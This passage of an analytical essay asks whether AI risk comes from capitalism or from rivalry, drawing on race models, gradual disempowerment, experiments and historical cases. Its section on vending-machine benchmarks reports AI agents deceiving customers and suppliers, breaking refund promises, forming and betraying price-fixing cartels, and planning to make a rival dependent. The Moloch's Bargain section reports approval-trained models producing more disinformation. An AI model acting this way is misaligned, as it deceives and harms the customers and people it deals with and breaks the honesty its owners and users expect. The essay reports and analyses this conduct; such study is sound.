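The figures are only illustrations, however, and the result is very sensitive to the payoff of 0 for being the only state to hold back. If that outcome means permanent subjugation and is worth −100, the game is still a trust dilemma, but each state has to be about 93% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival leads a government to build superintelligence. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a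 20% chance that its rival will build if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about checking an agreement. The project would need enormous data centres that other countries could easily observe, and they expect it to be distinguishable from most civilian AI work. That distinction looks doubtful while companies sell the same general-purpose systems that they hope to improve into superintelligence, so commercial AI development makes the agreement harder to check even if the motive for the race is purely military. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

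*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Dziuda's point about firms helps explain how this could happen. If a state is sure that its rival will go ahead, the catastrophe threatens it either way, so the size of the catastrophe gives it no reason to stop. But this reasoning fails if the rival would hold back in response to the state's restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

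A lot depends on whether competitors can see and respond to each other's moves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, even though both firms care only about profit. In between, either outcome can be stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide what it has built, because the firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

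Armstrong and colleagues found instead that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns about its rival can therefore use the knowledge to cut precautions but not to slow down in return. Openness helps when competitors can respond to each other, but in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that quicker detection can tempt a firm to let its rival stop first. A moderate increase in openness may therefore make an agreement harder before a further increase makes it easier. In their model, firms that trust each other too little never stop.

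Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their models require only that competitors gain from being ahead, lose from falling behind and would all suffer in a disaster. Depending on the conditions, firms that want only profit can hold back, and states with no interest in profit would race.

### Losing influence without a race

In all the race models, somebody sets off a disaster by advancing too fast. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without such a disaster, by losing influence as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, culture and the state.

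Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The more important reason, they think, is that institutions can't run without people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. An economy that ignored people would have neither workers nor customers. This is a fuller version of Alexander's point that some contests reward pleasing people, which limits the harm competition does, and they extend it to culture and government.

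AI may come to make better and faster decisions than managers about investments and suppliers, and a firm that insists on close human oversight then loses business to one that doesn't. A company can copy a trained AI system in hours, while a human expert takes years to train, and the employer must pay at least the minimum wage and social security contributions. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and without redistribution workers' spending shrinks too.

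In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable or even get richer but control an ever smaller part of the economy. In the harsher one, they can't afford necessities because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has a different safeguard, which is that songs, customs and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a destructive idea could spread without healthy human followers. People may welcome much of this change, since an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than they get from anyone they know.

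Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had to offer them something in return. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies with today's rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Rulers with such income can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they depend less on everybody else. They still need human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but replacing the police with machines would remove that limit.

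### Automated firms and selection among AIs

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell had described part of this process earlier, in a 2023 paper that Kulveit and colleagues quote. They imagined companies that automate their own decisions to work faster, and then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually the companies form a closed loop, which Critch and Russell call a "production web". They buy from and sell to one another, so they have no commercial reason to protect people from the pollution and resource depletion they cause.

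In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance, in addition to the other risks from AI, that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result. He placed most of the danger in the 2030s. This is a personal judgement, and Kulveit and colleagues don't give a probability.

Hendrycks looks at competition among the AI systems themselves. Natural selection can happen among any things, living or not, if they differ, new ones resemble the old ones, and some get copied more than others. For example, a company might prefer a modest, honest system, but if a pushier one brings in more money, customers will soon be dealing with many more copies of it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, that future AIs are likely to be among them, and that this may lead to human extinction.

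Selection favours whatever traits get a system copied, though, and these need not include selfishness. Farmers chose which cattle to breed, and cattle became docile. As long as people choose which AI systems to keep, selection may favour obedience. Hendrycks's argument becomes much stronger if automated companies make that choice, or if the systems learn to look obedient to the people making it.

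### Which steps need a market

The steps towards gradual disempowerment have different causes, and only some of them depend on private firms.

| Step | What drives it | Would it happen without private firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers leave decisions to AI | Rivals that do so win customers | Yes, if public firms also compete |
| People lose their spending power | Most people live by selling their labour | Not if they have another income |
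| Fewer people train for skilled work | Everybody expects automation | Probably |
| AI takes over culture | Its products are cheap and people like them | Yes, but perhaps more slowly |
| Armies and ministries automate | Foreign rivals do the same | Yes |
| Rulers replace officials who might disobey | Rulers want control | Yes, even without a rival |

Capitalism matters most to the loss of spending power. Workers are market-dependent in Wood's sense, so if nobody wants their labour, they have no other way to support themselves. Because of this dependence, workers who lost influence would also lose their livelihood, unless the government stepped in.

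Owning shares may not protect people for long either. Capitalists as well as workers might lose their influence to faster competitors. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

MacInnes and others argue in a 2024 study, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. States gave their citizens schools and rights partly because educated workers and willing soldiers made them stronger. If machines make states stronger instead, the same rivalry pushes them away from providing schools and rights. A socialist government with a dangerous neighbour would face that pressure too, though it might find it easier to keep paying its citizens.

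The steps in the last row of the table don't require competition, so they aren't a multipolar trap. A dictator with no foreign enemies would still want police who never refuse an order, and people who enjoy an AI companion aren't yielding to competitive pressure. A treaty that ended all competition would not stop these steps, so blaming the whole process on Moloch overstates the role of competition.

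### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people replaced by AI may not find new work, as people replaced by earlier machines always have. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex ones, but an AI that can do almost any mental task could do the new jobs as well. The argument holds if AI becomes that general and stays cheaper than people. The theory is hard to test for now because, in their illustration, wages rise at first and collapse only when automation is nearly complete, so healthy wages today would not be evidence against it.

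A second objection is that institutions keep one another in check. If companies stop paying workers, for example, the government can tax the companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. Paying taxes gives citizens some power over the government, and they would lose that source of power if they depended on the government for their income. Butterick has a similar worry about people who depend on an AI company for theirs. But citizens can vote out a government, unlike a company, so government payments would still be an improvement as long as elections worked.

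People might also notice the problem and stop it, as Parliament did when it limited factory hours. Kulveit and colleagues think the pressures in one area would weaken resistance in another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. They suggest laws that require human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect these to be stopgaps unless countries coordinate. Butterick points out that people without work have no labor to withhold, which is a reason to pass such laws while employers still need people.

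Another objection is that AI systems that do what their owners want should leave the owners in control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. An owner who understood this might still be unable to act on it, just as competition kept Marx's mill-owner from shortening the working day. But obedient and highly capable AI could also help people reach and enforce agreements, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, and it probably depends on who can afford the best delegates.

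Norway is an obvious counterexample to the comparison with oil states, since it has huge oil revenues and is still a healthy democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, so institutions that are strong when the money arrives may survive it, which is encouraging for countries that have such institutions now. But Norway's government still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so it has not yet faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

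## Experiments with people and with language models

The race models assume that competitors work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experiments can test this on real people, and lately on AI systems, because a researcher can give different rules to groups that are otherwise alike. A test of whether rivalry makes people reckless has to compare people who have a rival with people who don't, and a test of whether capitalism does has to change who owns the business or who keeps the profit. The two experiments that sound most relevant to an AI race make neither comparison.

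### A race game for pairs of strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited players through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Players represented companies and raced in pairs for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

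Unsafe choices put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that chance.

The average game should last nine rounds. For a game of that length, the rules imply the earnings below. The last column shows what people chose from the second round on.

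| Maximum risk | Each player earns, if both always choose Safe | Each player earns on average, if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At 10%, the players do slightly better if both are reckless than if both play Safe, so this isn't a multipolar trap. The game is much more like a trap at the two higher levels. A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it raises a player's average earnings from 59 points to about 100. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe, they end up far worse off than if both had played Safe.

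Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play safer at 90% than at 60%, and they expected each person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group afterwards. People in that group chose Unsafe more often, but they played months later and 69% were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

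The paper takes its title from patterns the researchers looked for after their predictions had failed. They analysed 338 of the 471 people they had recruited, having lost most of the others to time limits and a comprehension test. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

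The analysis they had planned in advance gives a weaker result. It allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, and it estimates a coefficient of only 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

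Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players with four simple strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last move. The simulation reproduced the overall pattern, but many other models probably would too, because there were only three group averages to match.

They conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but they kept that pressure constant by giving every player a rival. Someone playing alone would also have earned more per round by choosing Unsafe, and might have chosen it just as often. The danger also differs from the one in the race models, where a reckless winner causes a disaster for everybody. Reckless winners in this experiment risk only their own money, which people can do with much less guilt.

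### Training a model to win approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which takes the name Moloch from Alexander's essay, tested whether a language model that learns to win customers, votes or "likes" also learns to mislead people. The experiment used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

For the sales task, a model read a description of a real Amazon product and wrote two sales pitches for it. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty customers by playing characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each customer picked the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular pitch and discarded the other. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments on each pitch. The other two tasks worked the same way, with campaign statements for real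 politicians and social media posts about news articles. In all three tasks, El and Zou instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on products, candidates and articles they had not seen before. With the second kind of training, Qwen won 50.5% of the sales contests, 53.0% of the elections and 57.5% of the contests for likes. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. El and Zou used a further model, GPT-4o, to check the texts for harmful content, and it flagged the following shares:

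| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

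Nine of the ten rates rose, but most remained low. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Each model wrote about 1,024 test posts, so the count rose from roughly 17 posts to 49. Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter on the same task, even though its posts also became more popular. "Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

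An editor who reads Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6% figure. More seriously, the paper's summary pairs gains and harms from different tests. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from Llama under two different kinds of training. The training that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen.

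The word "bargain" also seems a poor fit for one result, in which the model gained almost nothing in return for the harm. Under the simpler kind of training, Qwen's misleading sales claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its win rate hardly moved from 50%. The increase looks more like a side effect of the training than a consequence of getting better at selling.

El and Zou partly replicated their own experiment, replacing the characters with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misleading sales claims still rose, by 19% and 18% on average. But the average rise in disinformation on social media shrank from 71% to 9%. The rise in campaign disinformation disappeared, and the models encouraged unsafe acts slightly less than before.

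El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on 38 real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can produce more persuasive text, though it is weaker than choices from 925 different people would be, because each participant made about 24 of them. It doesn't show that the false claims made the pitches more persuasive. The participants never received the product, so they couldn't find out that a "silicone" case was made of something else and complain. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims.

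El and Zou tested how a model changes when its training rewards only approval. Their experiment has little to do with competition between firms. The two "competitors" in training were drafts by the same model, and no firm went out of business when one lost. A monopolist that wanted to sell more phone cases could train a model the same way, as could a health ministry that wanted more people to like its posts. The experiment is therefore about misaligned optimisers, and it supports Boeree's complaint about reducing everything to a single number better than it supports Alexander's argument about rivals.

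### People with and without a rival

A large study of ordinary behaviour by Huber, Dreber and colleagues, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), does include the missing comparison. They present it as a test of whether markets civilise people, as Adam Smith expected, or encourage vices such as dishonesty, as Marx expected. Earlier experiments had not settled the question. In the best known, by Falk and Szech, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone, but later studies with other designs cast doubt on the result.

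Huber and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on the design. They asked research teams around the world to invent their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of them at the same time, in January 2022, with 18,123 people. Each experiment had one group that competed and one that didn't, and chance decided who went where. Three of the designs show how much they varied:

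- People solved puzzles and reported their own scores, at 10p for each correct answer. Those in the competing group got another 70p if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated.
- People moved sliders on a screen. In the competing group, the best of 25 players won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.
- People turned words into numbers, and those in the competing group received symbolic medals according to their rank. Everyone could then pay a little to increase or reduce the other players' money.

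On average, competition made people behave slightly worse. The effect was 0.086 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100. Results varied a lot between designs. There was clear evidence that competition made behavior worse in four of them and better in one. Huber and colleagues calculate that a new experiment of this type could plausibly produce anything from a moderate harmful effect (−0.48) to a smaller beneficial one (0.31).

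Even the small average may be a little too high. In four designs, more people dropped out of one group than the other, and excluding those designs reduces the effect to 0.066. When Huber and colleagues looked only at the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly, they found no convincing effect.

Two of the comparisons bear directly on the argument about Moloch. Alexander's rule is that people sacrifice a value when doing so helps them win. In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a player win, as it could in the puzzle contest. In the other 19 it couldn't, because the moral choice had no effect on the contest. If Alexander is right, there should be more harm in the 26. The second comparison is between 35 designs in which winners received money and 10 in which they received only rank or recognition. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to separating profit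 from rivalry. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in either comparison. They had not planned these comparisons in advance, and with only 10 designs in one group they could easily have missed a real difference. The result therefore doesn't refute Alexander, but it also doesn't support the idea that a cash prize is what makes competition harmful.

These experiments also leave out the threat of losing one's business, which both Alexander and Marx considered most important. That threat is why the sweatshop owner and the mill-owner behave badly. Losers in these contests only missed out on a medal or a modest prize, such as the £10 for moving sliders, and nobody had to win to stay in the market. The study therefore measures how much competition tempts people, but not the effect of market dependence. It also can't show selection, because no ethics committee would allow researchers to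 financially ruin participants who lost.

### AI agents in business

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, tests AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) by having them run a simulated vending machine business. In the main version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, one agent spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to Andon Labs' description in Futurism, this setup "leads to price wars and tough strategy decisions".

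An instruction to make as much money as possible was enough to produce some of the worst conduct, even without a rival. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of $8,017 in the solo test. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how the model promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then didn't pay it because "every dollar matters". According to Claude World, it also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had ordered from others too. The supplier cut its prices by 40%.

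By Opus 4.6's own account, withholding refunds saved it hundreds of dollars. The runner-up, Google's Gemini 3, finished more than $2,500 behind, so Opus 4.6 would probably have come first even if it had been honest and paid the refunds.

The agents misbehaved in new ways when they had rivals. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel with all three of its competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the other two to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

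Sol broke this agreement, as Mike broke the fish farmers' pact, because nobody could punish it. But the fish farmers' pact would have kept the lake clean, while this agreement would have raised the price of drinks for customers who had no part in it. The price war was a trap for the machines, but it benefited customers, as Mowshowitz and the defenders of markets say competition does.

Press reports made cheating look more profitable than it was. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) give Opus 5's balance in the competition as $11,182. According to TechFeed, that figure was its average balance when it ran the business alone. In the July Arena it finished with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

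Comparing the solo test with the Arena does not isolate the effect of rivalry. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes misconduct as more pronounced in the Arena, but a lone agent has nobody to fix prices with or betray, so it would commit fewer offences even if it were just as unscrupulous. TechRepublic also reports that the competing agents were told to make more money than the other models, so the instructions differed as well. A fairer test would give the agents the same instructions in both settings and count an offence that is possible in both, such as an unpaid refund.

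Comparisons between models are more informative, because models behaved differently under the same pressure. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes it as better aligned but worse at making money. Its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, returned to the earlier versions' behavior. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* records its plan to sell stock to a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In the Arena, where it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices.

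In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive at best. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it under the name "market stabilization".

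These results suggest that competition doesn't decide everything, because the competitor's character also matters. The models came from the same company, and one behaved better than the other in the same market. But the results also illustrate Hendrycks's worry about selection. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have preferred the earlier, less honest models to Opus 4.8. Whether that happens in practice depends on whether owners also care about lawsuits and angry customers, which a bank-balance score largely leaves out.

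The opposite problem arose when Anthropic, in a project with Andon Labs, let a version of Claude run a small real shop in its San Francisco office. Mischievous employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and the shop lost money over time. The shop used an earlier model, so the result doesn't show that later ones would be as easily persuaded. But a real customer who can walk up to the counter is much harder to deal with than a simulated one who gives up on a refund.

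### An experiment on ownership

None of these experiments varied who owned the business. In the race game, each player represented a company and kept their own winnings. The vending agents all worked for an owner who wanted the largest possible balance. The 10 designs without a cash prize in Huber and colleagues' study changed what people competed for, but did not include firms or public bodies.

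An experiment on ownership could adapt the race game so that everyone shares the danger. Two players would develop a technology while several bystanders watched. The more often the faster player chose Unsafe, the more likely everybody, including the bystanders, would be to lose their pay. If there was no disaster, the technology would earn a prize that grew with the faster player's progress, so players would have some reason to hurry even without a rival.

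The researchers would then vary three things independently:

- Rivalry. In half the games the faster player's side would take the whole prize, and in the other half the two sides would split it equally.
- Ownership. Private developers would keep their side's prize. Public developers would earn a fixed wage, and their side's prize would go to a group of citizens who could vote to replace them. With rivalry, two public developers would resemble two competing states.
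- Dependence. Some developers would have to earn a minimum amount in every stage or leave the game, while others would have guaranteed funding. A public laboratory can also live under the threat of closure, so this would apply to both kinds of owner.

The three views of AI risk predict different results. If capitalism is the cause, private developers should be reckless even when they split the prize, and public developers should be careful even when they have a rival. If rivalry is the cause, having a rival should make both kinds of developer more reckless by about the same amount. If capitalism makes rivalry worse, having a rival should make both kinds more reckless, but the increase should be largest among private developers who have to earn money to stay in the game.

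To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average that Huber and colleagues found, such an experiment would need about 2,100 people with a rival and as many without one. Testing whether the effect of rivalry differs by that much between private and public developers would take about four times as many people, roughly 17,000 in total, which is nearly as many as took part in all 45 of Huber and colleagues' designs. Several teams would also have to run their own versions, since a single design can easily produce a misleading result.

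A version with AI agents would be much cheaper. Copies of the same model could run identical vending machines for hundreds of simulated years, some on behalf of shareholders and others on behalf of a city council, with and without rivals. But the model was trained on a lot of text about companies and councils, so its behavior might just reflect what people have written about them.

The version with people has a similar weakness. Someone who plays a public official for twenty minutes has no career to protect and no pressure from a minister, and someone who plays an owner has no creditors. If the two behaved alike, it might only be because the roles lacked these pressures. A large difference would be harder to dismiss, because it would have appeared even with so little at stake.

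## Historical cases that separate profit from rivalry

History includes firms that made profits with hardly any competition, and states that raced one another without private owners. Sorting cases by profit and rivalry gives four combinations to compare, although the comparison lacks the random assignment of an experiment.

| | Strong outside rival | Weak outside rival, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Vehicle inspection in New York (2007–2010) and Chile (2013–2024); countries competing over labour standards | Leaded petrol in the United States (from 1923); a pact among German carmakers |
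| No private profit | The Soviet nuclear and rocket programmes (from 1945); the secret Soviet bioweapons programme (from 1973) | The draining of the Aral Sea (from about 1960) |

An outside rival here means one that could take customers, investment or security from anyone who held back. Something went wrong in all four cells, so neither profit nor an outside rival is necessary for people to do great damage. To learn how much each adds, we need cases in which one changed while the other stayed the same, and vehicle inspection comes closest to that.

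### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and private garages do most of the testing. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. The test earns a garage very little, but a satisfied owner comes back for service and repairs, which cost more than $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee.

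*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, and by slightly more after adjusting for the cars' age, model and mileage. The effect is small. One extra competitor led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

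The details suggest that cheating explains the higher pass rates. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer memory just before the test, and the rules made this much easier with cars from before the 2001 model year. For those cars, each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points, while for newer cars competition made almost no difference. City governments, universities and utilities also ran 442 stations that tested only their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other stations were nearby.

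New stations responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. They were also the most likely to fail, with 40% closing in their first year and another 34% in their second. This is some of the best evidence for the claim that market dependence makes rivalry worse, because the firms most at risk of failing bent the rules most when they had rivals. It isn't conclusive, since a new station also has more customers to win. Where there was no competitor nearby, new stations were stricter than old ones.

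The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. About half of the areas have only one. In 13 areas the government invited bids for extra stations, mostly because the number of cars had grown. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) compares the existing firms before and after a competitor arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The pass rate at the existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone it rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firm rejected about half as many dirty cars. The rise began at least six months before the newcomer opened, perhaps because the firm was already building a reputation for easy passes.

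Most of the change came when a firm got its first rival, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had plenty of competition and may have been cheating before another one opened. They also found that air pollution near the affected areas rose by about 20%. This result is less secure than the change in pass rates, because 20% seems like a lot for one extra inspection firm and an earlier study in California found that repairs after failed tests had no measurable effect on the air.

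The Chilean firms were private and sought profit both before and after the rival arrived, so the profit motive can't explain why they changed. The case is also a multipolar trap. Firms in an area share the same pool of cars whether they are strict or lenient, and a lenient firm risks losing its licence, so they would all do better if all were honest. Owners of dirty cars like the arrangement, but it harms everyone who breathes the air.

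Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single private firm, chosen by competitive bidding. Firms would then compete for the contract but not for individual drivers. Critics of capitalism might prefer public inspectors, and a 1998 study of California provides some support for that. State officials there rejected cars at more than twice the rate private garages did, but the officials also had no competitors. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of ownership from the effect of rivalry, and the Chilean results suggest that rivalry may account for much of the difference.

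### Do countries undercut each other's labour standards?

Governments might compete by being lenient about the treatment of workers, just as garages can compete by being lenient about pollution. The French finance minister Jacques Necker made this argument in 1788. A government that lets working conditions worsen makes its exports cheaper or attracts foreign factories, and other governments then have to follow. British mill-owners in Marx's day could escape such a race because they were all under one Parliament, but countries have no common legislature.

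Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, tested whether each country's labor standards moved with a weighted average of standards in other countries, using data from 135 countries over 17 years. They did, and the link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. A government that wants to attract investors can keep a good law in place but stop sending inspectors.

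Movement in the same direction is weak evidence of a race to the bottom, though. Countries might be copying one another's improvements, and the average would look the same. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) make this criticism and several others in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*. One earlier study treated wood exporters and steel exporters as close competitors because both goods fall into the same broad trade category. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead identified countries that sold similar goods in large quantities, and tested whether a country's treatment of workers got worse after its closest competitors' had. They found no sign of this in two datasets covering most of the world over nearly three decades.

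Davies and Vadlamannati were interested in competition for investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested only competition for export markets, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. But Im and McLaren (2021), in work they describe as preliminary, studied foreign investment and also found no strong evidence of an effect. They also argue that theory doesn't predict one. Stronger labour rights can deter a foreign company, but they also move some of its profit to local workers, which gives a government a reason to strengthen those rights.

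Working conditions got worse in many countries during these decades, but the evidence doesn't show that competition between countries was the general cause. Alexander's fourteen examples include governments that cut taxes and regulation to attract business, and his rule has had its most careful statistical test in this case. The rule fit the evidence much less well here than in Chile. One reason may be that a garage can pass a car in minutes at almost no cost, whereas a government that lets factories mistreat workers faces strikes, lost votes and a less skilled workforce.

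### Leaded petrol

On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol, at a cost of a penny, stopped engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power. Other additives worked too, but Kovarik's history *ETHYL* (2005) argues that GM chose lead because GM expected it to make the most money. In 1923 the chemist in charge, Thomas Midgley, estimated that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make about $36 million a year.

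Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT had already warned the company. One chemist who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Midgley replied that GM had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week, some of them after violent hallucinations. At least seven others had already died at plants run by GM and DuPont.

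New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. GM, Standard Oil and DuPont, now partners in the Ethyl Corporation, told a government conference in 1925 that there was no substitute. They knew this was false. Their own researchers had studied alcohol as an additive for years, and Standard sold a benzene blend so popular around Baltimore and Washington that the company felt unable to replace it. In 1926 a committee of medical experts decided that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that years of exposure might prove harmful and asked for more research. For the next forty years, most of that research came from a laboratory whose director was also Ethyl's medical director.

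Ethyl had very little competition during this time, since no other American firm sold lead additives until DuPont began to in 1948. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ethyl Gasoline Corporation v. United States* (1940), Ethyl licensed 123 refiners, including every leading oil company but one, and 70% of the petrol sold in the country contained its product. It also used this power to suppress competition among other firms. Its agents investigated wholesalers' "business ethics", meaning whether they kept to the big companies' prices, and it often refused a licence to those who didn't. The Court ruled that this broke the antitrust laws.

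Competition can't explain why Ethyl went on selling lead. No rival was about to ruin the company, which was making enormous profits and had other additives available, so its managers couldn't say they had no choice. Ethyl is the historical counterpart of the monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which stops the race but still takes risks with other people's lives. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports McFarland and colleagues' estimate that leaded petrol lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, or two to three points per person.

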